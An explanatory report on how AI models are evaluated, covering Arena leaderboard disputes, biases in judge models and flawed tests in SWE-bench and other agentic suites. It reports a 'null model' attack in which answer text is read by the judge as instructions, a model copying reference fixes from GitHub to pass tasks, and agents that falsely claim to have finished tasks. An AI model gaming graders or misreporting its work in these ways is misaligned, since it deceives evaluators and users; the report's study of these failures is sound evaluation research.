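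A 44-point spread would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between the variants, and LMArena argues that in this case a company is simply finding its best model. That is true if "best" means best at winning votes on Arena. A company that tries 27 variants can also learn which tone and layout voters like, and the resulting advantage persists as more votes come in because it isn't a measurement error.

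The part of the gain that comes from luck fades as votes accumulate. If a variant gained 15 points by luck over its first 2,000 votes, its rating will be about 7.5 points too high after 4,000 votes in total and 1.5 points too high after 20,000. But the error is largest on launch day, when the press reports the score. LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only for companies that had tested more than ten variants at once, so the ten copies in the example above wouldn't have triggered the label.

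LMArena's answer about the identical copies is statistically correct, because a 15-point gap with such wide margins of error isn't evidence of a real difference. But this also supports the criticism, since a company could have published the 1,069 rating and withheld the 1,054.

The two sides mostly agree on the shares of data. Singh and colleagues counted 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, separately from the 41 that are fully open source. The open-weight models received 29.7% of the data, and the two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%. The shares are unequal under either definition, since Google and OpenAI alone received 39.6%. On some days a model from one of them appeared in up to 34% of the comparisons, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

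More appearances give a company more prompts and votes to learn from. In the training experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena correctly notes that this doesn't measure the effect on human voters, but ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, so the result shows that training on Arena prompts helps a model with similar ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how many points this adds on the real leaderboard.

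Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Arena was defending its product, and many of the critics worked at Cohere, which began asking questions when its open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear too rarely on Arena. Cohere's researchers disclosed this. They asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. Arena promised more clarity but kept its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

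### Fragile rankings and rigged votes

Huang and colleagues studied how much a ranking depends on a few individual votes. Trying every subset of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation to find the votes that most influenced the gap between two models. They removed those votes, recalculated all the ratings exactly, and checked whether the order had changed. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to replace the top model on Chatbot Arena.

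This result is a good reason to ignore the difference between first and second place when the margins of error overlap, but it doesn't cast doubt on a lead of 50 points. For a model with 2,000 votes, removing one vote against an equal opponent changes its rating by about 0.17 points, and removing a defeat by a much weaker model changes it by perhaps twice as much. One or two votes can therefore reverse only a lead of less than a point, and a reader who checked the margins of error would already have considered those models tied. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings were more sensitive to removed votes when the scores were closer.

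Votes from MT-bench, an older test with expert voters and carefully written prompts, produced a more stable ranking. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the prompts explain this. Replacing people with judge models made no consistent difference to stability.

Dishonest voters could do more damage than a few missing votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues (2025) in which a few hundred added votes changed the top of the ranking. Arena hides the models' names, so someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. Another 2025 study, whose researchers included two of Arena's founders, showed that attackers can identify a model this way and then vote for or against it. Votes between two other models can also change the target model's rating, because the program calculates all the ratings together.

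How easy it is to manipulate the ratings in practice depends on Arena's defences, such as limits on repeated votes and checks for suspicious patterns. A company with a new model has a strong motive to try, because a difference of a few points can decide which model journalists call the best.

### Voters who disagree

Arena's overall ranking averages the preferences of everyone who votes, and the voters aren't a representative sample of AI users. About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed were about programming. The question "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular trick question for models, appeared 205 times. When Jung and colleagues split the prompts by topic, the order of the models changed from one topic to another. Someone who uses the overall ranking to choose a model for customer letters may therefore be relying largely on the preferences of software developers.

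Moondra and colleagues argued that Arena's overall ranking is largely misleading. They used about 89,000 Arena votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. By their count, 72% of these votes cancelled out, because each could be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as nearly two thirds.) The overall ranking gave the preferred model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of the votes.

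Neither figure is proof that groups of users disagree. If everyone had the same slight preference, and the better model in each pair won 64% of the time, 72% of the votes would also cancel out. A model needs a rating lead of about 147 points to have a 70% chance of winning, and few pairs have a gap that large because Arena tends to match models of similar strength.

The differences between languages are better evidence. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places when Moondra and colleagues ranked models separately within each language family. Grok 4, third overall, came last of the 52 models in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Even among the 15 languages with the most votes, where chance matters less, some models ranked near the top in one language and much lower in another. This is unsurprising, because developers train their models on very different amounts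 of text in different languages.

Moondra and colleagues calculated 388 rankings for groups such as Dutch speakers with creative requests, then searched for a small set that covered as many votes as possible. A set covered a vote if at least one of its rankings predicted the winner with enough confidence. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. But any ranking with wide gaps between its entries, together with the same ranking reversed, would cover every vote, because one of the two always places the winner above the loser. Five rankings can therefore reach very high coverage without describing five real groups of people.

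The separate rankings also had an unfair advantage because the researchers tested each one on the same votes that had produced it. Some came from as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models being ranked. With so little data, the program can fit nearly every vote by pushing the ratings very far apart. That may be why some rankings by language had gaps a hundred times larger than those in the overall ranking. A fair test would calculate each group's ranking from some of its votes and use it to predict the rest.

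The data also don't identify the voters. A vote for one model and an opposite vote the next day could come from two people with different tastes, or from one person who hardly cared. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that users look at the ranking for their own language and kind of task, as long as it rests on enough votes, and this advice doesn't depend on the five groups.

### Arena as a business

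Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses analyses of their models' performance, based on feedback from Arena's users. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

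Its rankings have changed as well. Agent Arena ranks agents that do users' own jobs and can be connected to their Gmail, Google Drive and other accounts. In October 2026, Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, which IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes. The index measures whether a model takes actions that nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first list, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

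These questions are more factual than "Which answer do you prefer?", and a user may not notice the failures. An agent that falsely reports success could win a vote because its report sounds good.

The new business creates two conflicts of interest. Arena ranks the AI developers who are its customers, and Constantin reports that its revenue depends on how much they use the service rather than recurring automatically. A developer unhappy with its rank could quickly spend less. Arena also now competes on its own leaderboard. In October 2026 it released a new version of Max, which passes each request to a suitable model, and announced that this version matched the leading models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost.

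TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* raised the issue of the leaderboard's independence before the October funding round. Investor lists published in 2026 include venture capital firms, the University of California's investment office and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. On that evidence, the leaderboard's financial link to the leading developers comes from sales, not ownership.

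Arena argues that the public decides the ranking and that anyone can check the calculation. It has published the code that turns votes into ratings and released sets of votes for researchers, including the data behind several of the studies above. In 2025 LMArena promised to remain a neutral and open space. In its October funding announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use.

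Open code and data make it harder to secretly alter a rating by hand, but they don't show which private variants a company withheld, how Arena decides which models to show more often, or what paying customers learn about voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, before the paid service existed, so their study can't show whether being a customer affects a company's rank.

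## How far can one model be trusted to grade another?

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. Evaluators use one when no answer key can cover all the good answers, as with a travel blog post or a plan for an experiment, and human graders would be too slow or too expensive.

### Scores, choices and checklists

In the simplest form of judging, the judge reads one question and one answer and gives a score, often from 1 to 10. Comparing twenty models takes only twenty sets of scores, but the scores tend to miss small differences between good answers, and they may all shift when the evaluator switches to a newer judge.

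A judge can also read two answers and pick the better one, like a voter on Arena. This reveals finer differences, but comparing every pair of models takes many comparisons, since twenty models make 190 pairs.

Other evaluators give the judge a rubric, a checklist that an expert wrote for the question. For a question about a child's fever, the rubric might require the answer to give the right dose for the child's weight and explain when to call a doctor. The judge decides whether the answer meets each requirement, and the score is the share of points earned.

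All three forms spread because they are cheap and fast. A developer can grade a whole benchmark after every change to a model, without waiting for thousands of votes. The judge can also write an explanation of each verdict for a person to check.

### Agreement with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the method. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. As the judge, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

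A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other when it stays close to the majority view. Suppose each person independently gives the majority verdict 89% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of cases. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a single person 89% of the time, so GPT-4's 85% agreement doesn't show superhuman judgment.

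The 85% also leaves out ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was switched. These made up over a third of the votes. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random choice would give 33%.

Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training for conversation, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Using a judge to choose between two of today's leading models is closer to the 70% case.

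Later tests of judges have moved towards difficult pairs in which one answer is verifiably right, as *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) describes. Most of the datasets listed in the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) use human labels, but one takes its labels from GPT-4 Turbo, so a judge could do well on it by sharing that model's biases.

### Order and length

An evaluator can test whether the order of the answers matters by showing the judge the same pair twice and swapping the answers the second time. To make this test hard, Zheng and colleagues used two answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question.

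| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Claude-v1 favoured the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, its verdicts were consistent 56.2% of the time. Three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the examples made each verdict four times as expensive.

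The usual remedy for a judge model that favours the first answer it sees is to ask it in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This removes the advantage of going first, but it doesn't make the model any better at comparing the answers. If the model always picks the first answer, every pair is scored as a tie.

Recent models' judgments still depend on the order in which they see the options. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how well models judge research proposals, found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities changed most also tended to be the least accurate, even with their verdicts averaged over both orders.

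Testing whether a model favors length when grading requires an answer that is longer without being better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

Better models can still be biased towards length. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used 375 controlled pairs of answers, found that this bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may not work on another's. An evaluator who changes judges therefore has to repeat the padding test.

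### Answers that resemble the judge's own

A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and for Claude-v1 the difference was 25%. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the data were limited. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether the bias was real. A controlled test would need the same answer in two models' styles, but rewriting an answer usually changes its quality.

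Later research suggests that model judges have a real bias. *Judging the Judges* cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognise and favour their own answers when acting as judges.

The bias extends to a judge's "students", models trained on text the judge wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge it tested clearly favoured its own student. The effect was larger for small students and hard to detect on subjective questions. This matters because many developers use a strong model to write training data, and that model is also an obvious choice of judge.

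One way to check for this is to have two judges compare the same answers from the same two students. If judge A's student wins 60% of the comparisons under judge A and 45% under judge B, the difference must come from the judges, since the answers are identical. Human verdicts on those answers can then help show which judge is further off.

A result in the MT-Bench paper may be an early example of a judge favoring text that sounds like a related model's. Zheng and colleagues trained the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by ChatGPT users. Its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The training taught it a style that GPT-4 rated highly but added little knowledge. Some of the MT-Bench gain was surely genuine, because the original model was poor at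 following instructions. The scores alone don't show how much of the gain, if any, came from GPT-4 preferring text that sounds like ChatGPT.

### Winning without an answer

Someone can also write an answer to fool the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model", which returns the same irrelevant text whatever the question. It reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto. On MT-Bench it scored 9.55 out of 10, higher than GPT-4's 8.99 in 2023.

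This kind of attack is possible because a judge model reads its instructions and the answers as one continuous text. An answer can therefore include passages that the judge treats as instructions, and correcting for length or formatting doesn't prevent this.

The researchers built this text on purpose, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary high scores are fake. Anyone who read a few of the answers would notice the trick at once, but in an automatic evaluation nobody may read them. The researchers also warn that a language model could write much less conspicuous versions. A basic check is to submit a blank answer, an off-topic answer and a fixed text, and confirm that all three get the lowest marks. A more carefully designed attack can still get high marks from a judge that passes this check.

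### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Even an honest judge with no obvious bias makes mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Let t be the true share of good answers, g the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers that it passes. The judge then reports

r = g × t + b × (1 − t)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the model it grades gives a good answer 60% of the time. The judge will pass 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 62% of the answers, which is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of mistake nearly balance. It would pass 90% if every answer were good and 20% if none were. This judge overrates models whose true score is below two thirds, underrates those above it, and shrinks a true ten-point lead to seven points.

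A worse error is ranking two models in the wrong order. Suppose a weaker rival gives good answers 55% of the time, but its bad answers are long and confident. If the judge passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, the rival's measured score is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 63%, which puts it ahead of the better model.

Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

t = (r − b)/(g − b)

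Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to judge models.

| | First model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 60% | 55% |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 20% | 30% |
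| Score that the judge reports | 62% | 63% |
| Corrected with each model's own pass rates | 60% | 55% |
| Corrected with the first model's pass rates | 60% | 61% |

The last row shows why an evaluator can't measure the judge's pass rates once and apply them to every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises sharing these rates between models only with a justification. It recommends reporting g − b for each model, which is 0.7 for the first model here and 0.6 for the rival, along with a confidence interval for the difference.

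People estimate the pass rates by grading a sample of the answers the judge graded. Say they grade 200 of the first model's answers and find 120 good and 80 bad. If the judge passed 108 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones, then g is 108/120, or 90%, and b is 16/80, or 20%.

These estimates have sampling error of their own, which the correction magnifies. If the judge has graded 1,000 answers, the usual formula gives its raw score a margin of error of about 3 points. Lee and colleagues' formula also includes the uncertainty in g and b, which brings the margin on the corrected score to about 8 points. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 7 points, so with this judge the corrected score is less precise than the share of good answers in the human sample. A judge that passed 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones would be worth using, because the margin would fall to about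 5 points.

To get more out of the same human effort, Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample first to find out which of the judge's two pass rates contributes more of the uncertainty. Most of the remaining effort then goes to grading that kind of answer. Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines the human grades with the judge's and can give a narrower margin, but Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the human-graded sample differs from the test. The older formula still works if the sample has a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's two pass rates stay the same.

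Detecting the rival's advantage in the example takes more work than correcting a single score. To distinguish a 20% pass rate on bad answers from a 30% one, people would have to grade more than 300 answers from each model, enough to find about 140 bad ones. Few evaluators who chose a judge to save money will want to grade that many.

### When the experts disagree

The correction treats human grades as the truth, which is less reliable for open-ended work such as research proposals, where experts often disagree. Baig and colleagues studied such a case with TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals.

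Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Afterwards, preferences matched 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident. In the recorded discussions, the most common reason for disagreeing was a different expectation of what would work in practice (23% of disagreements), and another 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

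The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. They calculated this by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't taken part in the first researcher's discussion. A more common calculation, limited to pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

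The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 first. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general agentic benchmarks. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. That result is even weaker evidence because it is the highest of 19 scores, and if all the models had guessed independently, the highest score would have been nearly 60% on average.

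Other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real ability to judge proposals. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it rated one proposal at a time. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right.

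In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models seem to have paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. The models and the researchers used the same rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on this. Yet the question was the main factor in 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs, compared with 5% for the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

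The comparison with people is not quite even. The human figure of 77% applies to pairs selected because a researcher was sure about them after a discussion, and a researcher working alone on a random pair would probably do much worse. The models had no discussion. Their task may also have been harder because Opus 4.6 both wrote and filtered the proposals, and may already have removed the flaws that a model notices easily.

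### Giving the judge something to check

Judges do much better when they have a reference answer to compare against. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could often solve the same problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer misled it. Asking it to solve the problem itself before grading reduced the failures to 6, though it often copied the mistake into its own solution. The failures fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate request, without seeing the answers, and put that solution into the judging prompt as a reference.

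GPT-4 wrote the reference answer itself, so its grading improved without outside knowledge. When the reference comes from a reliable answer key, a judge can agree almost perfectly with a checking program, as one did in Chandak and colleagues' tests of answer matching.

Rubrics work in a similar way when their requirements are specific. A model or a person can easily check whether an answer gives a dose of 250 milligrams. Deciding whether it "shows good clinical judgement" is almost as hard as deciding whether the whole answer is good, and a model scoring that item can again be biased towards length and a familiar style.

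Using several judges can also help. *AgentJudgeBench* cites earlier work in which a jury of different models had less bias than its individual members. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, because they learned from similar text or all favor long answers, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

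A model that grades prose well may not grade other work well. An agent's call to a tool, such as a booking system, is correct only if it names the right tool and fills in the right details, and a mistake in one field can cause others. *AgentJudgeBench* therefore tests judges on these calls separately and grades each call as wrong, partly right or right. A program that inspects the result checks many of these details more reliably than a language model does, if someone has written the right tests.

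## Do the automatic tests in agentic task suites grade work correctly?

Automatic tests can usually distinguish a weak agent from a strong one, but they make too many mistakes to show which of two strong agents is better. Some tests reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work. In most agentic task suites, the tests check only the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights may write that it has made the booking, but the test checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

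### The parts of an agentic task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known suite. It contains resolved issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the patch (the code change) that a human developer wrote for it. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, inside a container, an isolated environment with the software the project needs. It can read and edit files and run commands until it finishes or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

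The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 hand-made tasks for an agent working at a command line, such as compiling a program or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows one valid approach. In OSWorld, the agent operates a desktop computer with ordinary programs such as a web browser, and the grader compares the computer's final state with the expected one.

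Terminal-Bench uses tests written for its own tasks. SWE-bench takes most of its tests from developers who wrote them to check one particular patch, so they may not correctly grade a different patch that solves the same problem.

### Tests that reject correct work

In 2024, OpenAI tried to fix this by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers per task. It published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 tasks were flawed.

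In February 2026 OpenAI reported a much higher figure and stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks so flawed that even the best model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

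The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it required a specific implementation. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, called for diagrams that show a program's type hints. The human developer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't include that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any tests run.

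Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests that checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, in a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original patch fixed three separate issues with one function. The agent's description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, or about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks can pass correct work, but they may also pass bad work.

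Later models have scored above 83.6%, which would be the highest possible score if no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks. Progress before the audit was slow enough to fit such a limit, with the best published score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 without internet access on 492 of the 500 tasks, and it passed about 458. Even if every task it failed or didn't attempt was flawed, it must have passed at least 40 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests wanted from each project's conventions, or remembered the original fix from its training data.

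### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed as a successor. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its patches are often larger than its predecessor's, and each task has a human-written list of requirements. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

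If a model scores 80.3% on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. The model passed 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 were sound, so even if it solved every sound task, it also passed 56 to 105 broken ones. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed more than half of the broken ones.

This is possible because agents can still pass some broken tasks. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete patch passes. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. In other tasks, the agent can guess the unstated requirement or find the original fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351.

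Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that automatic audits had flagged. When one engineer changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the new version from its text alone. The team changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

| Main defect | Tasks | Likely effect on the score |
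|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or container | 247 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 141 | Too low |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Too high |
| The instruction reveals part of the solution or tests | 22 | Too high |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The total of 480 is not comparable with OpenAI's 200 to 249. For 223 tasks, the team changed only files used in grading, for example to stop a script from running a whole project's tests when a few were enough. Many of those tasks probably graded most patches correctly before the changes.

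Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, a score of 99.4%. The repairs account for some of this. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The old instruction implied the name "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No earlier run had solved the task, but all five systems in that comparison did once the instruction explained how to form the name. The new version also blocks internet access during the task, so the model can't have copied fixes from GitHub. It may still have remembered them from training, because they were public before the models were trained.

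### Tests that accept incomplete work

A test can only catch mistakes in the behaviour it checks. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for reuse, to a program called Flipt. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

Early estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests on SWE-bench vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a manual check of 251 patches written by an early agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. Another study, which covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified, found that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

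*SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for such patches by adding tests. The method first finds the code that a patch affects and generates tests for any part the existing tests miss. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass all the existing tests, and creates new tests to catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. If that rate applied evenly, a score of 80% would fall to 64%.

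Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, though. The researchers found problems in the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them. Making tests stricter risks recreating the pylint problem, especially if the new tests are based on the reference patch. Better tests have to catch more bad patches and still accept correct ones that look very different from the reference patch.

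### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of a real project may reject a patch that does everything the issue asks, because they also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's style. METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The maintainers also reviewed original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they would have merged only 68% of the human ones.

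METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores averaged 24 points lower than with automatic grading. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue.

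The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. Finding so few wrongly rejected patches doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because a flawed test still gives the right result when it fails an incorrect patch. The sample is also small, and 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

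Evidence from real projects supports this. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) less often than those of human developers. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent pull requests after maintainers accepted them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times the odds for a human pull request in the same projects. If 10% of the human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. But agents and people may take on different kinds of work, so this isn't a direct comparison of skill.

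Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade what maintainers care about. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that FrontierCode combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers correctness, style and the project's conventions. A patch that fails an essential requirement gets zero. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. The score is a weighted sum of rubric points, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the patches.

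### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

These problems aren't limited to software repair. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned them into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, based on earlier reports of faults and a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. It has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
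- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.
- **Reporting:** the benchmark's makers publish its data and code, describe its known flaws and explain how to interpret the scores.

The pylint test violates outcome validity. A container that lacks a necessary program violates task validity, because no agent could complete the task in it.

Each part lists specific checks. For example, benchmark makers should specify the versions of all tools, clear anything left over from previous tasks, keep the agent from accessing the answers, and run a reference solution to prove the task is possible. They should also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

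Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Its tests varied the numbers fed into a program but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so programs that would fail on other inputs still passed.

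OSWorld had the opposite error. Some of its browser tasks used live websites, and the grader checked for particular elements on a page. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in that part of the benchmark broke, and a leading open-source agent's score came out 28 points too low.

A checklist helps only if somebody acts on it and publishes the results. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

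### Harness, token budget and machine resources

Even if the tests are perfect, the score also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Most such comparisons use one run per harness, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

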